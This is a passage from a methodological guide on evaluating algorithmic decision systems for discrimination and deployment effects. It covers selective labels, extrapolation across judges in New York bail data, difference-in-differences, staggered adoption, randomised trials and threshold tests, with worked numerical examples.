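Without an experiment, a researcher can compare files that match in everything but race. This works under a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same recorded details, the race stated in the file must be unrelated to what the prosecutor would decide if the file described the person as Black, or as white. The condition fails if prosecutors also read witness statements that the researcher does not have, and those statements are more common in white people's cases. The comparison also requires Black and white arrested people with comparable files, and the researcher can check whether there are any.

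Suppose police arrest Black people on weaker evidence than white people. Prosecutors receive 100 strong and 100 weak cases against Black defendants, and 100 strong and 25 weak cases against white defendants. They charge 80% of the strong cases and 20% of the weak ones, whatever the defendant's race. The overall charging rate is 50% for Black defendants and 68% for white defendants, which makes prosecutors appear lenient towards Black defendants. Comparing cases of equal strength shows, correctly, that prosecutors charge both groups at the same rate.

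That result applies only to the prosecutors. If an officer exaggerated the evidence against Black suspects, a prosecutor who believed every report would pass the test but still carry the officer's discrimination into charging decisions. To measure the combined effect of arrest and charging, the researcher would have to start with everyone the police stopped. Even that group could reflect earlier discrimination, such as in where police chose to patrol.

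Gaebler and colleagues concede that the case Knox and colleagues studied remains hard. An officer who stops someone and then uses force has usually seen the person's race before making either decision, so it is difficult to imagine changing the race the officer perceives between the two decisions. Exceptions include a driver whose licence has a name that does not fit the officer's first impression.

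The reply works well where a second person decides from a written file. An evaluator could use it to study caseworkers who review claims that software has flagged, provided the evaluator has the files the caseworkers saw. The comparison would measure how caseworkers treat flagged people, but not any harm done by flagging them.

### When a system changes its own records

In an invented city, judges release 100 white and 100 Black defendants. In each group, 20 commit a new offence and police catch 10 of them, so the rearrest rate is 10% for both. The police then adopt software that moves patrols into mostly Black neighbourhoods. Released defendants behave as before, but police now catch 8 of the white offenders and 14 of the Black ones. The rearrest rates are now 8% and 14%, so an outcome test would suggest that the judges had become more lenient towards Black defendants. If the software learns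 from arrests, the extra arrests will also seem to justify its choice of neighbourhoods.

A model that decides who gets a loan or a job can bias its own retraining in a similar way. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example. The model multiplies one recorded characteristic, x, by a number θ and accepts anyone whose result is at least zero. Once deployed with any positive θ, it accepts only people with x = 1, all of whom turn out well. When the decision-maker retrains the model on these people alone, the best fit is always the largest θ allowed. The data include no rejected applicants, whose outcomes could show that a different θ would be better for the whole population.

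An agency can limit this problem by acting on a small random sample of cases, regardless of what the model recommends. For example, a benefits office could investigate 1 in 200 claims at random and use the results to estimate fraud among claims the model would never select. Courts have less freedom to do this, because releasing defendants at random could endanger others and jailing them at random would be unjust.

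### Filling in missing outcomes from similar cases

When nobody can collect the missing outcomes, a simple approach is to predict them from similar people whose outcomes are known. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns against measuring the gap between groups only among people a system has accepted, and uses a model to predict outcomes for the rest.

Such predictions are unreliable if the decision-maker knew something that the records leave out. Take 100 defendants with the same age, charge and criminal history. The judge releases 60 of them, and 15% of those commit misconduct. The judge detains the other 40 because they looked agitated at the hearing. A model that has only the court records would predict a 15% misconduct rate for them too. If agitation was a warning sign and 40% of them would have committed misconduct if released, the true rate for all 100 is 25% rather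 than the predicted 15%.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which records are enough to calculate how accurate and fair an algorithm could be. Among defendants with the same recorded details, the decision to release must be unrelated to the outcome, and defendants of every recorded type must have some chance of release. If judges act on information that isn't in the records, it may be possible to calculate only a range for accuracy and fairness.

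The treatment chosen for a patient with a brain injury can determine whether anyone ever learns if the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates predictions separately for patients whose outcome is certain and patients whose outcome experts had to guess. This is better than dropping the uncertain patients, but a model that matches the experts' guesses may be repeating their mistakes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) instead calculates the full range of risk among the worst cases that is consistent with the known outcomes. It also ranks the missing outcomes by how much learning each one would narrow that range relative to its cost, which could help an agency that can afford only a few extra investigations.

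### Extrapolating across judges

Courts that assign judges by rota offer a better way to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. No judge releases everyone, but researchers can compare misconduct under judges with different release rates and estimate what it would be if every defendant were released.

Suppose three judges receive similar defendants.

| Share released | Misconduct among those released |
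|---|---|
| 60% | 12% |
| 70% | 14% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 100% (extrapolated) | 20% |

Misconduct rises by 2 percentage points for each 10-point increase in the release rate. Going from 80% to 100% release therefore adds 4 points, so the estimate for all defendants is 20%. Researchers can make this estimate separately for each racial group.

The estimate includes a guess about the defendants whom even the most lenient judge detained. For every 100 defendants, that judge released 80, and an average of 12.8 of them committed misconduct. An overall rate of 20% implies that 7.2 of the 20 detained defendants, or 36%, would also have done so. If 60% of them would have, perhaps because this judge detains only very dangerous people, the overall rate would be 24.8%. With no assumption about the detained defendants, it could be anywhere from 12.8% to 32.8%. If the most lenient judge released 95% of defendants,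 the range would be only 5 points wide, so the method works best where some judges release nearly everyone.

Extrapolation, like marginal outcome tests, requires that judges receive similar defendants and affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining them. It does not require judges to rank defendants in the same order, but differences in skill can still distort the line. If the most lenient judges were also the best at spotting risk, their defendants' misconduct rates would be low for such high release rates. A line through the three points would then be too flat and underestimate the risk of the full group.

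The simplest way to check the estimate is to fit curves as well as a straight line and see whether the answers differ. An evaluator can also extrapolate something already known for everyone. For example, a researcher can use court records to calculate a predicted risk for all defendants, detained or released. The researcher can then extrapolate the average predicted risk from released defendants alone and compare the result with the true average for the whole group. This is a useful check on the method, but it can't detect problems caused by information missing from the records.

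### Release decisions in New York

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold and colleagues used this method on 595,186 cases that came before 268 New York City judges between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Comparing cases from the same courts and times reduced the gap from 7.2 to 6.8 percentage points. They wanted to find how much of the gap would remain between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released.

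In a hypothetical example, a judge sits on a court where extrapolation puts the court-wide average misconduct risk at 20% for white defendants and 25% for Black defendants.

| Per 1,000 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would comply if released (estimated) | 800 | 750 |
| Released and comply (recorded) | 672 | 600 |
| Release rate among those who would comply | 84% | 80% |
| Would commit misconduct if released (estimated) | 200 | 250 |
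| Released and commit misconduct (recorded) | 128 | 150 |
| Release rate among those who would commit misconduct | 64% | 60% |

The judge releases 80% of white defendants and 75% of Black defendants, a gap of 5 percentage points. Among defendants who would behave the same way if released, the gap is 4 points. The remaining point comes from the difference in average risk between the groups. The calculation uses only each group's average risk and the recorded outcomes of released defendants, so it doesn't require a list of everything the judge considered.

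In New York, Arnold and colleagues estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would miss court or be rearrested if released. Using these averages, they estimated that white defendants were 4.2 percentage points more likely to be released than Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. They attribute this difference, which is 62% of the 6.8-point gap in release rates, to discrimination in the release decisions. The other 38% reflects the difference in average risk. Fitting a straight line or a simple curve instead gave 5.4 points, or 79% of the gap.

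The direction of the result does not depend on one choice of curve. If the estimate of average misconduct risk for white defendants is right, the average for Black defendants would have to be 51.6%, 8 points above its estimate, for the 4.2-point gap to disappear. With only the bounds implied by a release rate of 90%, the gap is between 4 and 7 points. When Arnold and colleagues extrapolated predicted risk as a check, the 95% interval contained the true average for Black defendants but narrowly missed the true average for white defendants. The results were also similar when misconduct meant only missing court, which depends less on policing than rearrest does. However, when they allowed judges' behaviour to change more freely over time, the estimates became too imprecise to rule out zero discrimination.

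The measure averages two gaps, one among people who would comply and one among people who would not. These gaps can cancel out, so an evaluator should report them separately. The invented judge who jailed twice as many compliant Black defendants as compliant white ones would score zero, because the judge also released more of the Black defendants who would commit misconduct. In New York, both gaps appeared to favour white defendants, though the separate estimates were imprecise.

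### Why an outcome test misses part of the gap

Arnold and colleagues' measure includes accurate statistical discrimination, which a marginal outcome test does not detect. In Grossman and colleagues' example, the judge who releases everyone with a 10% risk and detains everyone with a 40% risk treats defendants with the same risk alike, so a marginal outcome test should detect no discrimination. But the release rate among defendants who would comply is 78% in the first group and 69% in the second, and among those who would commit misconduct it is 37% and 27%. The average gap is nearly 9 points, almost as large as the 10-point difference in overall release rates.

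Whether this should count as discrimination is partly a legal and moral question. Grossman and colleagues argue that it arises from the risk distributions and does not show unequal treatment. Arnold and colleagues answer that a defendant who would comply is less likely to be released because of their group, and that American law can prohibit a practice with this effect even if it is unintended. The two sides could agree on all the numbers and still disagree about this, so a report that two-thirds of the New York gap came from discrimination should explain that it uses the broad definition, under which accurate predictions can discriminate.

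Arnold and colleagues also fitted a model of judges' decisions to separate the causes. In the model, the misconduct rate was 65.1% for marginal white defendants and 57.6% for marginal Black defendants, which suggests that judges set a stricter threshold for Black defendants. The standard error of this gap is 3.8 points, so the evidence is only borderline. Black defendants' higher average risk also reduced their chances of release. Judges had less precise information about Black defendants' risk, which increased those chances because it made judges rely more on the group's average, and that average was below the threshold for detention.

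The model can also estimate what would happen if judges passed the marginal outcome test. Raising Black release rates until the thresholds were equal would turn the model's 4.7-point gap in favour of white defendants into a 4.2-point gap in favour of Black defendants. Lowering white release rates instead would leave a 0.6-point gap in favour of Black defendants. These figures rely on more assumptions than the original 4.2-point estimate, but they show how judges could pass the test and still release people with the same misconduct potential at different rates.

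### A hypothetical algorithm in the same courts

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used the same New York cases to study a machine-learning model that no court had adopted. They trained it to predict misconduct from the current charge and criminal history, leaving out race, ethnicity and gender. They then set the cut-off so that the model recommended releasing 73% of defendants, the same share that judges released.

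The algorithm recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, which was about three-quarters of the total gap of 10.4 points in its recommendations. A simpler model, inspired by a widely used risk assessment, had a gap of 6.7 points. Leaving race out of the data did not prevent the gap, because characteristics such as criminal history are related to race.

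Most of the gap came from people who would commit misconduct. Dividing the published estimates gives a recommended release rate of about 65% for white defendants in this group and 49% for Black defendants. Among defendants who would comply, the gap was statistically significant only when the algorithm recommended release for a much smaller share of defendants. So the 7.9-point average gap does not mean that the algorithm would wrongly detain an extra 8% of compliant Black defendants.

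Ignoring detained defendants would have reduced the estimate by 1.2 points, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Selective labels had only a modest effect here, perhaps because New York's judges released nearly three-quarters of defendants. An agency that sees outcomes only for the 1% of cases it acts on would have much less outcome data.

On the same measure, the judges' own gap was 4.2 points. If judges had always followed this algorithm, the gap between defendants with the same misconduct potential would have almost doubled. Real judges override recommendations, so the comparison does not predict what would happen if New York adopted the algorithm. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) report in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* that correcting for unseen outcomes and removing the differences in the algorithm's inputs eliminated this kind of discrimination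 and made its predictions more accurate.

### What overrides cost in a mid-Atlantic city

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city that was among the first places to introduce a pretrial risk assessment. The judges saw an algorithm's score and recommendation for each defendant but often overrode the recommendation.

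An override can mean that a judge wants to release more or fewer people than the algorithm does, or that the judge disagrees about who is risky. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

cost of overrides = misconduct among defendants the judge released − misconduct among those the algorithm would have released

Suppose a judge releases 70% of defendants, and 18% of those released commit misconduct. The algorithm would have released the 70% with the lowest scores. The judge detained some of these people, so the court does not know what they would have done. Other judges saw defendants in the same score range. If judges who released 80%, 85% and 90% of this low-scoring group saw misconduct rates of 13%, 13.5% and 14%, extending a straight line through these points to a 100% release rate gives 15% for the whole group.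 The judge's overrides therefore added 3 percentage points of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues repeated this for score cut-offs that covered the judges' range of release rates.

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made override decisions no better than random ones. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These results are the same in the published article and earlier versions. In the 2023 working paper, the estimated average increase in misconduct from overrides is 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

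One objection is that judges who seem unskilled may be giving up some accuracy for fairness. But in an earlier draft, Angelova and colleagues found that the less accurate judges had a larger gap than the algorithm in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The results were similar when misconduct meant only missed court dates, only new crimes, or a measure weighted by the social cost of each kind of misconduct. A judge who detained people for some other reason might still be wrongly counted as unskilled, although judges may legally consider only the risk of misconduct.

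The more and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar in the court records. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. Less skilled judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the more skilled judges said they paid more attention to mental health, substance abuse and money. This evidence is suggestive, but it is a reason not to give every judge the same freedom to override the algorithm.

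The study compares judges who have the tool with the tool alone, not a court before and after adopting it, so the 2.4-point difference is not the effect of deployment. For example, two courts could both have 18% misconduct with judges using the tool, and 15% if the tool made every decision at the same release rate. Overrides would then add 3 points of misconduct in both courts. But if misconduct before adoption was 20% in the first court and 17% in the second, adopting the tool reduced it by 2 points in the first and increased it by 1 point in the second.

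## Estimating the effect of deployment with difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences estimates how a risk score changed judges' decisions by taking the change over time in courts that adopted the score and subtracting the change in courts that didn't. Comparing the adopters only with their own earlier decisions would be misleading if detention was falling everywhere, and comparing them only with the other courts would be misleading if those courts were always more lenient.

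*Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the 1840s and calls it the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. To study detention, an evaluator needs only the detention rate. Courts record whether each defendant was detained, so selective labels are not a problem here.

### The calculation

In an invented state, some counties give judges a risk score and the others do not.

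| Share of defendants detained | Before | After | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting counties | 40% | 32% | −8 |
| Other counties | 38% | 35% | −3 |

Detention fell by 8 points in the adopting counties, but it also fell by 3 points where judges had no score. If the adopting counties would have had the same 3-point fall anyway, they would have reached 37%. They reached 32%, so the estimated effect is −5 points:

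effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before) = (32 − 40) − (35 − 38) = −5

Difference-in-differences requires parallel trends, meaning that without the score, detention in the adopting counties would have changed by as much as it did in the other counties. The two groups can start at different levels. The method estimates the average effect of deployment in the counties that adopted the score, and judges in the other counties might respond differently.

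A regression gives the same answer:

detention rate = a + b × adopter + c × after + d × (adopter × after) + error

"Adopter" is 1 for adopting counties and 0 for the rest, and "after" is 1 for the later period. The estimates are a = 38, b = 2, c = −3 and d = −5, where d is the effect. The regression also produces a standard error. Researchers often replace the first three terms with a separate constant for each county and each period, a version called two-way fixed effects.

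The evaluator has to decide whether to average over counties or over people. Baker and colleagues give the example of Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which some states expanded in 2014. To find the effect in the average county, they count every county equally and estimate that the expansion raised deaths among adults under 65 by 0.1 per 100,000 in its first year. To find the effect on the average adult, they weight counties by population and estimate that it lowered deaths by 2.6 per 100,000.

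Whether changes are measured in percentage points or as percentages can matter even more. Suppose detention falls from 10% to 5% in the comparison counties and from 40% to 30% in the adopting ones. If the adopting counties' rate would also have fallen by 5 points without adoption, it would have reached 35%, and the effect is −5 points. If it would also have halved, it would have reached 20%, and the effect is +10 points. This choice matters less when the comparison counties start at a similar rate. In the first example, assuming equal percentage falls instead of equal point falls changes the estimate only from −5 to −4.8 points.

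### When detention falls and the racial gap widens

Suppose that half the defendants in each set of counties are Black and half are white. The same rates might break down as follows.

| Share detained | Before | After | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, adopting counties | 46% | 40% | −6 |
| Black defendants, other counties | 43% | 40% | −3 |
| White defendants, adopting counties | 34% | 24% | −10 |
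| White defendants, other counties | 33% | 30% | −3 |

The score reduced detention by 3 points for Black defendants and by 7 points for white defendants, so it widened the gap between the two groups by 4 points. In the adopting counties, the gap grew from 12 points to 16, while elsewhere it stayed at 10. A reader who saw only the average effect of −5 points would miss the wider gap, and one who saw only the effect on the gap might conclude that the score had harmed Black defendants.

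The gap estimate can be right even when the separate estimates are wrong. If the adopting counties also hired more public defenders, and this cut detention by 2 points for both groups, the score's true effects would be −1 and −5, but its effect on the gap would still be 4 points. If the new defenders cut detention more for one group than the other, the gap estimate would be wrong too. The gap estimate is also less precise than the separate estimates, because it combines the sampling errors of eight averages instead of four.

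### The steps of a study

1. Find out when officials really began using the system, which may be months after the agency signed a contract. The method assumes that the system had no effect before the start date. If judges changed their habits during training, the start date is the training, and the evaluator may want to leave out the months between training and full use. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) offers a way to see how much early reactions and unequal trends together could alter the result.
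2. Choose comparison sites under the same laws, with similar caseloads and decision rates, before looking at what happened after adoption. Sites that never adopted may differ from adopters in lasting ways. Sites that adopted later may have done so because of their earlier results.
3. Plot the decision rate for both sets of sites over several earlier years, separately for each racial group if the study will report on the gap.
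4. Estimate the effect for each period after adoption. Effects may grow as officials get used to the system, but a later estimate also needs the trends to have stayed parallel for longer.
5. Look for other explanations and test whether the result survives them.

### How much unequal trends could matter

The earlier years in the invented state might look like this.

| | Three years before | Two years before | Year before | Year after |
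|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting counties | 44% | 42% | 40% | 32% |
| Other counties | 40% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
| Difference, in points | 4 | 3 | 2 | −3 |

The difference was already shrinking by a point a year. If it would have kept shrinking at that rate without the score, one of the five points is not an effect of the score.

Researchers commonly test whether trends before deployment differ by a statistically significant amount, and go ahead if they do not. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, describe three problems with this. There is often too little data for the test to detect a difference that matters. Keeping only the studies that pass introduces further bias. Evaluators may also still want to learn something from a study that fails.

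The Medicaid example shows the first problem. None of the yearly differences before the expansion was statistically significant, but they averaged 2.3 deaths per 100,000, which is larger than all but one of the estimated effects after it. The earlier years therefore neither support parallel trends nor rule them out.

Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the pass-or-fail test with a range. Let δₜ be the part of the difference between adopters and others in year t that the system did not cause, measured from the year before adoption. Parallel trends means that δₜ is zero in every later year. Rambachan and Roth suggest assuming instead that

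yearly change in δ after adoption ≤ M × largest yearly change in δ before adoption

where both changes ignore the sign. In the invented state, the largest earlier change was 1 point. With M = 1, the effect in the first year lies between −6 and −4 points. M would have to reach 5 before the range included zero, so only a break in trend five times as large as any in the earlier years could explain the whole result. In the second year, the range around the estimate is twice as wide, because the differences can add up.

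Their other main restriction, which suits trends that drift steadily, limits how much the slope of the difference can change from one year to the next. If the slope cannot change at all, the 1-point annual decline continues and the effect is −4. If it can change by half a point, the effect is between −4.5 and −3.5. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) also projects the earlier difference forward, as a line or a curve, but produces a single estimate. This is neater but requires more confidence that the earlier pattern would have continued.

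These ranges leave out sampling error, which Rambachan and Roth's software, HonestDiD, accounts for. For Medicaid, the largest earlier change was about 4 deaths per 100,000, so with M = 1 the first-year effect lies between −6.6 and +1.4. Allowing for sampling error widens this range to between −11.1 and +5.1, which is too wide to be of much use. An evaluator with this kind of result should report that the data are inconclusive.

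### Other explanations for the change

**Reforms introduced with the system.** A county might introduce a risk score under a law that also ends cash bail for minor offences. Difference-in-differences then measures the combined effect of the law and the score. The best way to separate them is to compare the county with others that adopted the law without the score. Another is to compare cases the score covers with cases it doesn't. Suppose judges see the score only for felonies, and detention falls by 5 percentage points for felonies and 3 for misdemeanours, both relative to other counties. If the law affected both kinds of case equally, the score reduced felony detention by 2 percentage points.

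Economists call this a triple difference. The effect on the racial gap is calculated the same way, with race in place of the type of offence. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs*, warn that subtracting one ordinary difference-in-differences estimate from another can give badly biased results when sites adopt at different times, or when trends are parallel only among sites with similar characteristics. In either case, evaluators need methods designed for triple differences.

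Difference-in-differences can mislead when a crisis prompts adoption. Suppose a county normally detains 36% of defendants. A released defendant commits a notorious murder, judges detain 44% the following year, and the county buys a risk score. Detention then returns to 36% as the panic fades. If detention rates elsewhere stayed the same, the estimated effect is −8 points, even though the score did nothing. A plot of earlier years would show the spike, and using the year before the murder as the baseline would give an effect of zero. The evaluator should also read council minutes and procurement papers to learn why the county adopted the score when it did. Adoption because of a county's long-standing detention rate is less of a problem, since constant differences between counties cancel out.

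**Spillovers to comparison sites.** Judges in neighbouring counties may copy the adopters. If copying caused 2 points of the 3-point fall in detention in the comparison counties, detention there would have fallen by only 1 point without it. The true effect on the adopters would then be −7 points instead of −5. Policing software can cause the opposite error if it pushes crime into the next district and searches follow. The evaluator can repeat the analysis using only distant comparison sites, and compare nearby sites with distant ones to see whether the neighbours changed.

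The estimate of −5 points is the effect of making the score available, whether or not judges looked at it. If they opened it in only a quarter of cases, dividing by a quarter suggests an effect of −20 points in those cases, but only if having the score available changed nothing in the others. Usage logs can show whether decisions changed more where officials used the system more, but heavy users' decisions may have been changing for other reasons. The appendix by Baker and colleagues also explains that comparing levels of use can require a stronger version of parallel trends. If hardly anyone used the system, an estimate near zero is not evidence about what it would do in regular use.

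Sites can also start and stop using a system or a particular setting. British police chiefs, for example, dropped their stricter face-matching cut-off after a month. Many versions of difference-in-differences assume that a site keeps a system once it adopts it, so an evaluator would have to treat the time under each setting as a separate period and consider whether the effects of one period lasted into the next.

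A new chief judge or a jail closure affects everyone in a county at once, so three counties with 50,000 defendants each do not provide 150,000 independent observations. Roth and colleagues recommend calculating standard errors at the level at which adoption was decided, usually the county or the agency. The usual formulas for these errors still perform poorly when only a handful of sites adopt the system.

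One alternative is a permutation test. When one county adopts the system and 39 do not, the evaluator calculates the same estimate for each of the 39 as if it had adopted. If three of them show a fall at least as large as the adopter's, then 4 of the 40 counties have a fall that large, and the evidence that the system caused the adopter's fall is weak. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) also mentions synthetic control, which builds a weighted average of comparison sites that closely tracks the adopter before adoption. This can help when the adopter is a large city that no other place resembles, provided there are many earlier periods to match.

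### When sites adopt at different times

Agencies often adopt a system over several years. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2025), in *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time Periods*, call two-way fixed effects by far the leading approach to studying such staggered adoption. The regression has a constant for each site, a constant for each period and a single coefficient for having the system in use. That coefficient averages many two-by-two comparisons. Some are what Roth and colleagues call "clean" comparisons, between new adopters and sites that have not adopted. Others are "forbidden" because they use sites that already have the system as the comparison group for new adopters.

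Forbidden comparisons bias the estimate when effects change over time. Suppose an evaluator has two years of data on three kinds of county, and only a risk score affects detention.

| | Effect in year 1 | Effect in year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early counties, with the score in both years | −2 | −8 | −6 |
| Late counties, with the score in year 2 | none | −4 | −4 |
| Counties that never adopt | none | none | 0 |

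Comparing late counties with those that never adopt gives −4, which is correct. Comparing them with early counties gives −4 − (−6) = +2, because the early counties' growing effect looks like a general fall in detention. The regression averages the two results according to how many counties of each kind there are:

coefficient = (1 − w) × (−4) + w × 2

where w is early counties' share of all the early and never-adopting counties. With equal numbers, the coefficient is −1. With three early counties for every one that never adopts, it is +0.5, which suggests that the score increased detention when it reduced detention in every county that had it.

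The error disappears if the effect is immediate and constant, and it is usually small if most sites never adopt. But AI tools may not have constant effects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compares open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor at different times with similar projects. It reports faster development in the short term and more complex code in the long term. It avoids forbidden comparisons by using an imputation estimator, which predicts each project's results from observations without the tool and subtracts the prediction from the actual result.

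Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator keeps the clean comparisons separate. It groups sites by the period g in which they adopted, then calculates an effect for each group in each later period t:

effect(g, t) = average change from g − 1 to t in group g − average change from g − 1 to t in sites that have not adopted by t

For counties that adopted in 2022, the effect in 2023 is their change from 2021 to 2023 minus the change over the same period in counties that had not adopted by the end of 2023. The evaluator then averages these effects using weights chosen for the question, such as each group's number of defendants. In the invented example, the estimator drops the early counties, which have no data from before adoption, and gives −4.

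The evaluator can restrict the comparison group to sites that never adopted the system. This excludes later adopters, which may have adopted because their decisions had recently changed, but it leaves less data, and sites that never adopt may be unusual. Baker and colleagues prefer to include later adopters in the Medicaid example, and advise researchers to state which version of parallel trends they assume.

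The average effect by years since adoption can also mislead, because different counties contribute to different years. If the data end in 2023, counties that adopted that year contribute only to the average for the first year. The effect may therefore seem to grow only because the earliest adopters responded most. Repeating the calculation with only the counties observed for the full period would show whether this is the reason.

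### When to randomise instead

An agency that cannot introduce a system everywhere at once can choose at random which sites get it first. Apart from the system's effect, any difference in trends between early and late sites is then due to chance, so the evaluator does not have to account for crises or for why some counties were keener than others. Baker and colleagues point out that random timing makes difference-in-differences unnecessary, since other methods are then more precise. Randomising is possible only before every site has the system, and it makes most sense when there are many sites or officials, they have little contact with one another, and it is acceptable for some to wait.

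Randomising individual cases is easier, but it may not measure the effect of adopting a system. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score, only in even-numbered cases. The trial measures the effect of adopting the score only if the judge handled odd-numbered cases as if the score did not exist and even-numbered cases as if it were always available.

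In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) doubt both assumptions and describe three ways a judge's response could depend on the experiment itself. Judges might follow recommendations more readily if they see them more often. They might follow fewer if the tool flags so many people as high-risk that they cannot act on every warning. They might also lose trust after seeing the tool make mistakes.

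In the first of these models, a judge who disagrees with the tool follows it with probability

J = b + a × share of cases in which the judge sees the tool

and the effect on detention is J × ρ, where ρ is the average difference between the tool's recommendations and the judge's usual decisions. Suppose b is 0.2, a is 0.6, and the tool would detain 10 points more defendants than the judge. A judge who sees it in half of cases has a J of 0.5, so the trial finds an effect of 5 points. After full adoption, J is 0.8 and the effect is 8 points. The trial underestimates the effect by a × ρ ÷ 2, or 3 points.

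Too many warnings can instead make the effect of full adoption smaller than the effect measured in the trial. Suppose J starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.4 times the share of all cases in which the judge sees a high-risk flag. If the tool flags half of defendants, J is 0.4 in the trial, where the judge sees the tool in half of cases, and 0.3 under full adoption, where the judge always sees it. With the same 10-point difference, the effect is 4 points in the trial and 3 points under full adoption.

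Raji and Liu suggest randomising judges as well as cases, so that some judges always have the tool and others never do. When they simulated different designs using the Dane County records, the estimated effect on decisions changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women but barely changed for white men. The simulated judges followed assumed rules, so the results show how much the design could matter, and real judges may behave differently. The researchers who ran the trial tested for spillovers between cases and found none that were statistically significant. Raji and Liu reply that this test examined the order of cases and could not detect whether judges respond to the overall share of cases with a score.

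A trial that randomises judges needs dozens of them, or good records of how each one decided beforehand. With only two judges, an evaluator cannot tell the tool's effect from an ordinary difference in strictness, however many cases the judges hear. A larger trial could give some judges the tool in every case, some in half and some in none, which would also show whether the effect depends on how often a judge has the tool.

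### A field experiment in college admissions

Deliberately showing officials a misleadingly low score for some people would be unethical. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, avoided this at a selective US university by training two models to predict who would be admitted, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, and neither was clearly the better choice for the coming year. Each gave applicants a score from 1 to 10.

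For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the admissions officers, who did not know which model had produced it. The two scores differed for 73.2% of applicants. Among these applicants, the average difference was about 2, and whether officers saw the higher or lower score was random.

Seeing the higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The effect did not grow steadily with the difference between the scores. When the first model's score was higher by 3, showing it appeared to lower the probability of admission by 3.7 percentage points, while for some other differences the effect was the opposite. Lee and colleagues conclude that officers' decisions barely depended on which score they saw.

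The experiment rules out effects much larger than 1 percentage point, but it does not rule out an effect that an applicant would care about. The university admitted only about 4% of the applicants whose lower score was shown, so an increase of 1 point would raise their chances by a quarter.

A small effect could mean that officers gave the scores little weight, or that they relied on the scores but ignored modest differences between them. The university presented the score as a rough guide for directing attention, not as a cut-off, and officers also read essays and recommendation letters. An agency that treats a score as a recommendation could get a very different result.

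Every application in the experiment came with a score, so the experiment measured the effect of seeing one score instead of another, not the effect of deployment. Having any score at all might have changed which applications officers read first or how long they spent on each. With a fixed number of places, having scores could also change who was admitted without changing the overall admission rate. Withholding scores from a random set of applications would measure some of these effects, but officers who had seen thousands of scores might judge an unscored application differently from officers who had never seen any.

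## Using outcome and threshold tests before and after deployment

An outcome or threshold test can't estimate a deployment effect if it uses only decisions made after an agency adopted a system. The test describes the standard officials apply now, which may be the same one they applied before adoption. Running the test on older records as well shows whether the standard changed, and running it at sites without the system helps to show whether it would have changed anyway.

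Suppose a threshold test gives these estimates for two sets of police forces.

| Search threshold | Before | After | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| White drivers, adopting forces | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Minority drivers, adopting forces | 10% | 8% | −2 |
| White drivers, other forces | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Minority drivers, other forces | 11% | 9% | −2 |

An evaluator with only the adopters' later records would correctly find that officers search minority drivers on weaker evidence, with a gap of 7 points. But 5 of those points were there before the system arrived, and the gap also grew by 2 points in forces without it. Applying difference-in-differences to minority drivers' thresholds gives (8 − 10) − (9 − 11) = 0. If thresholds in the two sets of forces would have moved in parallel without the system, it did not change the threshold for either group, though it may still have changed thousands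 of searches.

### Three ways a system can change decisions

A system can change the threshold officers apply, the information they have about each driver, or the pool of drivers they stop. Let N be the number of drivers from a group whom officers stop, t the threshold, and S(t) the share of those drivers whose estimated risk is at least t. Then

number of searches = N × S(t)

decision rate = S(t)

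success rate = average risk among drivers at or above t

Extra information changes the risk distribution, and so changes S(t) even when t stays the same. A change in the pool changes N, and usually the risk distribution as well, because officers are stopping different people. If officers' estimates are accurate, extra information about the same drivers raises the estimated risk of some and lowers that of others, but can't change the average. A change in the pool can change the average.

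The invented police department in which 10% of stopped drivers carry contraband shows how each change affects the two rates. Its officers search at a threshold of 20%, and λ, which sets how closely drivers' risks cluster around the average, is 10.

| What the system changes | Drivers stopped | Search rate | Searches | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 13.4% | 134 | 28.0% |
| Information (λ falls to 5) | 1,000 | 16.8% | 168 | 32.7% |
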